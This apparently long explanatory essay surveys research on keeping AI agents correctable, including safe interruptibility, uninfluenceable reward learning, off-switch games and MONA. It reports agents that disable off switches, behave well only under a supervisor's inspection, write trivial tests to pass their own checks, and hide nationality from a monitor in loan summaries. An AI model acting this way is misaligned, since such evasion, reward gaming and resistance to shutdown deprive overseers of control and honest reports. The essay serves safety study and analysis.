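Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small world where an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and chance reverses 10% of its choices. In simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. For each algorithm, all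 100 training runs ended in the same policy. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual SARSA | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

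The evolved policy scores highest because it behaves well under inspection and exploits the flaw in the reward function afterwards. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA get caught nearly every time and never adapt. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are preferable despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. That seems right if somebody is watching and will fix the flaw, but the two agents don't tend to behave any better.

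Two further tests used gridworlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, an agent on its way to a goal may be stopped permanently unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward, but after drinking it the agent moves at random 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA left the off switch alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. (Individual runs of Virtual SARSA fluctuated in the off-switch world, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.) No algorithm both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky, because a rule that ignores one kind of interference also ignores the other.

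A designer can sometimes separate the two. If the learning rule records the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out, the whisky's effect counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the bottle. This works only if the modification depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state. The designer must also decide in advance which disturbances the agent should notice.

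Another gap concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward and are now common in training large models. In an additional experiment, Langlois and Everitt found that the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, behaved unlike any of the other four algorithms, but they left the analysis for later. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether policy-gradient methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

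These experiments modify actions but not the reward function, whereas a new instruction also changes the rewards. An ordinary Q-learner in the ten-hour job would receive B's pay after the switch and could learn that provoking the switch earns it more. To make it TI-ignoring, a designer would have to score all its experience, including the hours after the switch, by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a hypothetical objective may further constrain training.

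### What a false forecast costs

A TI-ignoring agent in the ten-hour job expects ten hours of task A and on average gets 6.5. This error does no harm in that job, because working is also the best use of the time before the message. But it can lead the agent to choose badly when the benefit of an action comes late. Suppose the agent could spend the first five hours building a machine that then does 2.2 hours' worth of ordinary work each hour. It expects 11 from building and 10 from ordinary work, so it builds. But half the time its instruction switches to B after hour 3, and the unfinished machine is useless for B. Building therefore yields 5.5 on average, against 6.5 for ordinary work, so the agent does worse even by its present instruction.

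The agent also doesn't prepare for new instructions or keep its options open for them. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people interrupt every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, which they say may need a completely different solution. A TI-ignoring agent would start a delivery at 1:55 as if no interruption were coming. In the gridworld, it has no motive to push rocks into corners to defeat a later change, but it will still push one there if that is the quickest way to earn reward now.

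The most serious problem may be that the agent has no reason to protect the instruction channel. In their earlier paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues studied a forerunner of the TI-ignoring agent called the ignorant agent. They proved that it gives the same score to any two policies that act identically on the world but make different changes to the agent itself. It might therefore damage its own circuits or install a useless policy, and its later performance could be arbitrarily bad. In the ten-hour job, suppose that switching off the message receiver takes no time and saves a little power for task A. A TI-ignoring agent would switch it off to save power, not to stop the message, but the user could no longer reach the agent. It would also have no reason to avoid building a helper that ignores the user, although Soares and colleagues wanted an agent's successors to obey shutdown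 commands too.

An agent can ignore future changes to its instructions and still keep track of past ones. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones whose navigation policy keeps a running memory of its flight. After a supervisor took over temporarily and returned control, the risk of collision rose because the memory included manoeuvres the policy hadn't chosen. They then gave the policy a signal showing whether somebody had overridden its last action, and changed how its memory used that signal. The best design cut collisions after interruptions by 74% and flew no worse without interruptions. The standard policy had also trained with interruptions, so the study didn't test agents that ignore them. But the results suggest that hiding interruptions from an agent altogether may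 make it dangerous when it resumes control.

### Can a capable agent keep to a forecast it knows is false?

A capable agent would presumably learn that users change their minds. We might then expect it to notice that it is wrong to plan as if its instructions will stay the same, and to correct its plans.

The best reply is that the false forecast is part of the agent's objective, not its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out in the self-modification paper that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still optimise the ignorant objective. Such an agent could predict correctly that the user will probably send the message after hour 3, but it would choose an action by computing what would happen if it stayed on task A throughout. More knowledge would only help it answer that hypothetical question accurately.

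The simulated inspection offers some support. Because of how the software broke ties, Q-learning and Virtual SARSA began with the honest policy and earned close to 2. They then learned to exploit the flaw, fell to nearly −3 and stayed there, although the supervisor caught them repeatedly. Their experience contained all the evidence they needed, but the learning rule did not let it affect their choices. However, these agents were tables of numbers in a world with three states and could not reason about their own design.

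Yudkowsky argues in *Interruptibility* (2017) that such results don't carry over to an AI that pursues future outcomes and realises it must keep running to achieve them. Safe interruptibility changes what an agent learns after an interruption, so it doesn't help if the agent foresees an interruption before experiencing one. This is a fair criticism of relying on a learning rule alone, but it has less force against a TI-ignoring planner, which leaves changes of instruction out of its calculation even when it can foresee them.

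Yudkowsky's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an advanced AI that knew about the code that makes it interruptible would have no reason to want that code to continue to exist. Whether it would remove the code depends on which forecast it uses to evaluate the removal. If it uses the TI-ignoring forecast, it expects a change to its later selves to make no difference, so it sees nothing to gain. It would see a gain if it used an accurate forecast, but an agent that does so for this decision is already TI-considering. A consistently TI-ignoring agent therefore has no motive either to change its design or to preserve it.

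Pressure could still come from outside the agent, since a developer who selects systems by the reward they actually collect would discard the Q-learner at −2.6 and keep the evolved policy at 2.7. Another danger is that an agent could become TI-considering by accident, which is easier to cause than to undo. A TI-ignoring agent wouldn't guard against the change, but a TI-considering agent on task A would resist being changed back, because a TI-ignoring successor would leave the message alone.

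## Can an agent plan for new instructions without steering them?

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't prepare for new instructions. An agent can prepare for them if it has a single fixed objective, to serve what the user wants, and treats each instruction as evidence about what that is. A new instruction then changes the agent's beliefs but not its objective, so the agent has no reason to stop itself from learning more later.

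In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call this approach uninfluenceable learning and describe two versions of it, direct learning and the counterfactual reward function.

### Instructions as evidence

A direct learner assumes that the user has a fixed intended reward function, whose parameters Θ* the agent never sees. It starts with a probability for each possible Θ*, called the prior. When the user provides data, such as a command, a rating or a demonstration, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

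P(Θ* | data) ∝ P(data | Θ*, state, action) × P(Θ*).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that a user who wanted Θ* would have provided these data. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under its updated probabilities, accounting for what it may learn later. It can't alter Θ*, and falsifying the data would only mislead it when it makes later choices.

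According to Claim 4 of Everitt and colleagues, the only reason a direct learner may have to influence the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim depends on versions of the three assumptions behind Claim 2: the data do not affect the world directly, the intended reward function does not help predict what will happen next in the world, and rewards do not depend on the data themselves.

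In the gridworld where the starting reward function wrongly favours rocks, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds, and gathers them. Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, it has a reason to visit the user. If the world also contained an unreliable source of updates, the direct learner would not learn from it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. A robot can act at once and bypass its human overseer, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the robot's action is equally likely, by its own estimate, to be worth 2 or −1 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1 on average, because a human who can tell whether the action is good will allow it only if it is. The robot therefore gains by keeping the switch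 working, but the gain depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value and on the human choosing reasonably well.

### Asking, and pressing for an answer

Suppose the user in the ten-hour job is equally likely to want task A or task B, and the agent will learn which from the message after hour 3. An hour on the wanted task is worth 1 and an hour on the other is worth nothing. If the agent waits for the message, it guesses for three hours and then works on the right task for seven, for an expected value of 1.5 + 7 = 8.5. If it spends hour 1 asking the user, it works on the right task for the remaining nine hours, which is worth 9. Blocking the message or forging one would take an hour and leave nine hours of guesswork, with an expected value of 4.5. The agent therefore asks the user, since that has the highest expected value.

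So the agent has an incentive to get the answer early, but not to change it. This incentive weakens as the agent grows more confident, and if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to be right, waiting is better than asking. The incentive is much stronger when the user volunteers nothing, because the agent would then expect only 5 from guessing and would gain by spending up to five hours on getting an answer.

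Asking the user a short question is harmless, but Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They accept that they can't rule out incentives of this sort, so their claims for uninfluenceable learning are weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents. In principle, a direct learner would not interrogate a user who hates it, because that user's intended reward function penalizes interrogation. But this works only if the agent's prior gives enough weight to such reward functions. The danger is greatest when the information is valuable and getting it harms the user in ways the designer forgot to account for.

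An assistant might also deceive a user to learn what the user wants. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistants that share the user's goal but must learn what it is. In one example, a user picks one of two computers for a job. Both are built for ordinary processing, but the assistant makes one look built for graphics processing. The user's choice then reveals a preference that the assistant can use to schedule later jobs. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer needs to do this if it and the user can communicate freely and without limit. They add that real communication takes time and that each side may misunderstand the other.

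Whether a trained system asks depends on what its training rewarded. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies language models that handle retail requests and are rewarded only for the final state of the shop's database. When the user's "yes" to a proposed action was missing, an untrained model asked again 74% of the time. After training with simulated users who always supplied everything, it went ahead without the confirmation 78% of the time. Training with users whose messages had gaps had a different drawback, because users then had to say about 50% more (28.7 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1).

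### When the agent can choose the answer

Asking is only useful if the answer is evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The banker's reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor's gives 1 for being a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child can choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

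Now suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. The child accepts this penalty to steer the answer, even though under either reward function alone, asking her only loses a point.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it should expect to learn. Write h for a complete history of actions and observations, π for a policy, and E[R | h] for the average of the reward functions the agent might learn from h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, the sum over all histories

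Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every π. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts an outcome that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. With a riggable process, there is always some reassignment of the rewards that would make the agent do so.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns reward if the other side wins. White and black are each still 50% likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule and loses on purpose, because losing is easier than winning.

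Uninfluenceable learning is a stricter condition. It requires each possible environment μ to come with its own fixed probabilities for the right reward function, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's history can then affect what it learns only by revealing which environment it is in. If the child's parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with even odds, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whomever the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her would make banker the right career for certain, and asking him would make it doctor, so that world has no fixed answer.

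Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This offers limited reassurance, because it also applies to the agent that throws chess games. The matching uninfluenceable process may have to learn strange objectives, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Uninfluenceability prevents an agent from changing the objective it should expect to learn, but doesn't ensure that the objective is sensible.

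### The instruction that would have come

An agent can also make a riggable process uninfluenceable by asking what the process would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, so it can write one itself. If the agent must instead maximise the function that somebody would have written had nobody switched it on, writing its own gives it no information about that function.

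Everitt and colleagues call the result a counterfactual reward function. The designer picks a fixed safe policy, and the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed that policy. The agent then pursues that function by whatever actions work best. According to Claim 5, under the original three assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence its implemented reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

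In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can predict that this visit would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its behavior depends on the choice of safe policy. If the safe policy were to stand still, the user would not have corrected the reward function, and the agent would gather rocks.

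Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small board with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard learner adopted the answer of the first parent it reached, and treated the two careers as equally likely if it asked neither. A counterfactual learner used the answer it would have heard by walking straight to the mother. The researchers treated her answer as correct.

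| Parents' answers | Learning process | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | unriggable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, even odds | uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

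In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother and back for an answer it could have predicted, because the answer counts only once the agent hears it. When both parents would say "doctor", it goes straight for the money without asking either of them, since not asking leaves a 50% chance that banking is right. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer.

### What the designer has to get right

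Direct learning depends heavily on the likelihood, which the designer has to specify because the agent never observes Θ* and so can't check from experience how wishes and data are related. A common choice is to assume that people usually pick the better option and make big mistakes less often than small ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. It may not describe ordinary people well either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to get what they want, and finds that some inference methods keep their guarantees while for others no guarantee is possible. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from, and finds that some of these errors do no harm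 on average while others badly distort what the robot learns.

An agent with a wrong model may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case where an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent score the bad outcome of the risky action as +54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever it learns about the user, and ignores an order to shut down because the order gives it no reason to stop. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, and Carey shows that nothing the human does can make the average outcome positive. If the programmers instead hard-wire the agent to obey shutdown orders, the human can get an average outcome of 0.9, unless the agent finds a way to avoid reaching the point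 where it would receive the order.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore an instruction, because users make mistakes. But a shutdown button is mainly a safeguard against designers' mistakes, and a direct learner obeys it only if the relevant part of its model is correct.

An agent with a correct model can learn what a person wants and still disobey. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user and an assistant each have information that the other lacks. In one example, always waiting for the user's approval gives an average payoff of at most 1, while a policy that sometimes goes ahead without approval gives 7/4. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a chatbot that manipulates its user's decision about whether to shut it down, works out what the user values, and then does the opposite of what the user asked. The user benefits because the chatbot shuts down whenever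 it should. Claim 4 doesn't exclude this, because a reversed request is just as informative to an agent that knows it is reversed. But if the user comes to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot does harm.

The counterfactual approach doesn't need a hand-written likelihood, because the agent can learn from experience how users change reward functions. It can then estimate what they would have done under the safe policy, as long as they would have responded in the same way. However, it may ignore an update that they would not have made under that policy. This seems a serious weakness, since people often correct an agent for something it has just done wrong. For example, if the safe policy is to sit idle, the agent may ignore a user who stops it for botching task A, because an idle agent would never have received that correction.

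Both approaches can also take a lot of computing. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a direct learner to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the houses had more than 10^400 possible designs. A standard reinforcement learning method gave no help. Their method, which predicts the person's actions and searches through possible plans, cut a simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When a person removed one extra block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest.

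Better engineering probably can't remove some limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms with which a person and an assistant can, over many rounds, approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve a huge class of apparently intractable problems. The 63% guarantee assumes that the person's preferences don't respond to earlier rounds.

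Uninfluenceable learning also conflicts with the wish to keep correcting an agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns uninfluenceably about what people want but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

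### Leaving out some of an action's effects

A designer can also let the agent predict new instructions but give it no credit for influencing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variables behaved as they would have under a default action. This removes every causal path from the action through a delicate variable to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to control those variables.

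The simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is blocking it. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores its plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long route. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

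Many of the earlier designs fit this scheme. A current-instruction agent freezes the delicate variable, its reward function, at its current value, while a counterfactual agent sets it to what a default policy would have produced. *Human Control* discusses a version for shutdown called causal indifference. The agent plans for worlds with and without the shutdown instruction, and gives these worlds weights that its actions can't change.

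This rule produces the behaviour the designer wants in the original ten-hour job, where the user switches the agent from A to B with probability 0.5. With B at 2 an hour, waiting scores 13.5. Blocking or provoking the message takes an hour, and the agent still assumes 50% odds, so either scores 12.5. The gap is 1 whatever B's hourly reward. The agent also prepares for the switch. With B at 1 an hour, a TI-ignoring agent would spend five hours building the machine for task A. An agent with fixed odds scores that plan at 11 if no message comes and 7 if one does, an average of 9, so it prefers ordinary work, which scores 10. Carey and Everitt add that such an agent avoids building helpers that won't shut down, but has no incentive to keep the user properly informed.

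Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on simulated recommender systems whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. That may be true of a reward function stored on a separate computer, but is much less certain for a person's opinions.

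The designer must also decide what to protect and what the default is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that it is often unclear which variables and arrows correctly describe a real training setup. The default could be how people's wishes would have developed without the agent, but nobody observes that directly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't reveal the effects their method needs, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

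## Can an overseer's foresight replace the agent's own?

Leaving delicate variables out of an agent's calculations works only if the designer knows which variables those are. The designer of a myopic agent doesn't need to know this, because the agent gains nothing from anything that happens after its present step, including a change to its instructions.

In hour 1 of the ten-hour job, working on task A scores 1, while blocking or provoking the message scores 0. A myopic agent therefore works on A, regardless of how much B would score or how likely the switch is. If the message comes after hour 3, only B scores from then on, so the agent moves to B. Like a TI-ignoring agent, it neither prevents nor causes the change, but it doesn't need a false forecast to behave this way. It can predict the switch accurately because the prediction doesn't affect its score.

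The agent also loses most of the benefits of planning. It won't spend five hours building a machine that makes later hours more productive, because the first hour of building gives no reward. It won't spend an hour asking an undecided user which task to do either, because guessing gives an average reward of 0.5 in that hour and asking gives 0. It will also switch off the message receiver if doing so takes no time and saves a little power. An overseer may be able to correct all of this by adding a score for how useful each action looks for the future.

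### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind, which he called an approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. When playing chess, it would choose the move that looks best to its overseer, even if it could find a stronger move that the overseer wouldn't understand.

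According to *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, an approval-directed agent would follow its user's instructions almost automatically, even when it seemed to have a better idea. The essay's example is an agent that could learn everything about its user's wishes by taking the user's brain apart. A direct learner avoids doing this only if its prior gives enough weight to the harm. An approval-directed agent only has to predict that the user would disapprove, which is not difficult.

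Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a training procedure. One learner proposes an action, and the system usually takes it. Occasionally, a second learner may challenge the proposal with an alternative, and if it does, a human operator scores both. The learners choose as if every action will be scored, so the operator needs to score only a small share of them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave the idea a mathematical form and tested it on language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state s, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action a that maximises

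reward(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards.

A MONA agent maximises

reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to judge how good the action looks, without checking how it turned out.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways training can give an agent foresight. Ordinary training credits an action with whatever rewards follow it, whether or not anybody understands why they followed. MONA removes this source of foresight and leaves only the overseer's foresight, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways that somebody predicted would be useful.

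Suppose the user in the machine example will certainly stay with task A. An overseer who understands the machine predicts that starting to build it will lead to 11 hours' worth of work, compared with 9 more after an hour of ordinary work. The agent scores building at 0 + 11 and working at 1 + 9, so it builds. If there is instead a 50% chance that the user will switch to task B, and an hour of B is worth as much as an hour of A, the overseer's estimate for building falls to 9, while the estimate for working stays at 9. The agent now scores building at 0 + 9 and working at 1 + 9, so it works. A TI-ignoring agent would start building the machine in both cases. The overseer can also disapprove of switching off the message receiver, which gives the agent a reason to keep the instruction channel open. A TI-ignoring agent lacks this reason.

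### What the theorem removes, and what the overseer can put back

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it and so on, and every state affects a reward that the agent counts. By the path rule from *Agent Incentives*, the diagram therefore admits a control incentive on every state and reward from the present step to the last. For a MONA agent, only the present reward and the present approval count towards the choice of an action. Control incentives therefore exist only on the present state, reward and approval (Theorem 3.1).

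A MONA agent gains nothing by influencing a command, rating or new reward function that arrives at a later step. But it can still gain by making its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

The theorem covers only what an agent gains, not everything it does. Steps that each look best to the overseer might still add up to a harmful plan by chance. Farquhar and colleagues consider this far less dangerous than a search for such plans, because plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by luck. A trained system might also have acquired goals of its own that extend beyond the present step.

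The theorem also doesn't limit what the overseer approves. Suppose the overseer in the ten-hour job rates actions by the hours of task A they will lead to. Working then scores 1 + 5.5 = 6.5 and blocking the message scores 0 + 9 = 9, so the agent blocks the message without using any foresight of its own. But if the overseer rates actions by the hours spent on whichever task the user wants at the time, working scores 10 and blocking scores 5.5, because after blocking there is a 50% chance that the agent spends the last seven hours on a task the user no longer wants.

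The paper also proves that a MONA agent acts optimally if the approval equals the total reward that an optimal agent would go on to collect. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as proof that a short horizon doesn't have to reduce performance. But "optimal" here means optimal for the reward function as implemented. If that function has a flaw that a long plan could exploit, an overseer who accurately predicted future reward would approve of each step of the plan. The overseer therefore has to predict what will be good, which may differ from what will earn high reward.

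### Easy tests, loan decisions and a blocked camera

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward for unwanted behaviour through several actions that work only together. They tested it on three tasks where such hacking is possible. For each task, they trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, using the same feedback. The only difference was whether rewards for later steps also reinforced earlier ones.

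In the first task, the agent is a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that receives a programming problem in plain English. It writes ten tests, and another copy of the model scores them for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes a program and earns reward for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. The agent therefore helps set the standard for its later reward, much as an agent might influence its next instruction.

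Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that wrote very easy tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every time. The MONA agents, also trained in ten runs, wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. They earned less reward than the ordinary agents but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests that neither group saw in training. The MONA agents tried easy tests during training, but writing them earned no extra reward in that step, so the agents didn't learn to keep writing them.

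To get this result, the researchers had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, because it was already too good at programming for training to improve it. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

In the second task, the agent summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the summary. A monitoring model reads the summary and subtracts reward for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. The researchers invented the applications so that an applicant's cash flow matches the "right" decision 70% of the time and nationality always matches it. The reward is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that relies on cash flow can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses nationality can average 1.

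In all five runs, MONA agents scored about as well as is possible using cash flow alone. The ordinary agents scored well above that, yet the monitor almost never objected to their summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The ordinary agents had learned to pass on nationality in a form that the monitor missed.

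One experiment suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the agents to hide nationality. Farquhar and colleagues reversed the penalty's sign by mistake and rewarded the agents for mentioning nationality, but the agents still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

They also checked whether the two steps worked together by giving the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting it decide. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting how the model already interpreted summaries. Later the agent did considerably better than the copy because it had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better than the copy could, which is multi-step hacking in the full sense.

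The third task is a gridworld in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this. For MONA, the researchers derived the approval from a policy that pushes in a single box as intended, and the agent learned to do the same.

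In a further test, MONA training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the training removed this habit. This matters because an agent that didn't already know the hack might avoid it merely because it never came across it.

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works when a suitable overseer is available, but weaker evidence about how often it would matter. The researchers designed the tasks to make hacking easy to see, and both language tasks last only two steps. They also built a third language task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could profit by taking turns to win at low prices. Agents with ordinary training tried colluding this way but didn't settle on it, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent.

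### Approval that depends on outcomes

Asking a person to judge every step is slow, so a designer may be tempted to estimate an action's usefulness by trying it out. Farquhar and colleagues tested an apparently sensible way to do this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changed, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary.

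The agent was still myopic and had no reason to help its later self. But it could now earn approval by getting the frozen model to make the decision that was rewarded. It soon learned again to hide nationality in its summaries in a way that influenced the frozen model's decisions. Later outcomes could now affect the agent through the approval it received in the present.

Approval can depend on outcomes to varying degrees, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a spectrum of methods, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

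| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this action | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay and not mention that it is a hack |
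| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulation or for real, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation and uses the result | Only hacks that rely on something missing from the simulation lose their reward |
| Lets the AI finish the task for real and uses the result | The training amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

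They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. The frozen-model experiment illustrates the fourth method.

The third method shows why accurate predictions aren't enough. Traders in a prediction market on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the reason for the prediction. In the ten-hour job, if B paid 2 an hour, a market that accurately predicted the agent's total pay would give a higher forecast for provoking the switch.

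A designer can still put a lot of effort into the approval. The overseer might commission research on an action's consequences or ask the agent to explain its reasons first, although an explanation also gives the agent a chance to mislead. Some feedback from the world is probably harmless too. In the discussion under the blog post, Shah suggests that the overseer of an agent that uses a computer should see the immediate result of each action, because this would prevent many silly mistakes. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link on a restaurant's website, the agent can go back at the next step.

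### How long should a step be?

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or some response that it could react to, such as a reply in a conversation. MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a step. In the programming task, for example, some agents wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty eventually removed any advantage in doing this, but MONA itself gave the agents no reason to avoid it.

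Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's case for the method therefore depends on the assumptions that people can judge a single action more easily than a long plan and that hacks within a single step usually do less harm. Both become doubtful if a step is long enough. In the ten-hour job, suppose B yields no reward and a single step covers six hours. Waiting for the message scores 4.5 over that step and blocking it scores 5, so the incentive to block the message returns unless the overseer notices the blocking and disapproves.

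Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. More capable agents need shorter steps, and the researchers admit that nobody knows how severe this limit would be for a system far beyond human ability.

A designer can also keep the steps short and have the agent count the actual rewards of the next M steps, relying on the overseer's approval for everything after that. Counting one step gives MONA, and counting every step gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a discount factor, this rule counts nearby rewards in full and ignores actual rewards beyond the cutoff.

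The safe value of M depends on how soon interference produces a net gain. With B at 2 an hour and no approval, an agent in the ten-hour job provokes the switch if it looks six hours ahead but not if it looks four hours ahead. It would make the same choices in jobs lasting six and four hours, respectively.

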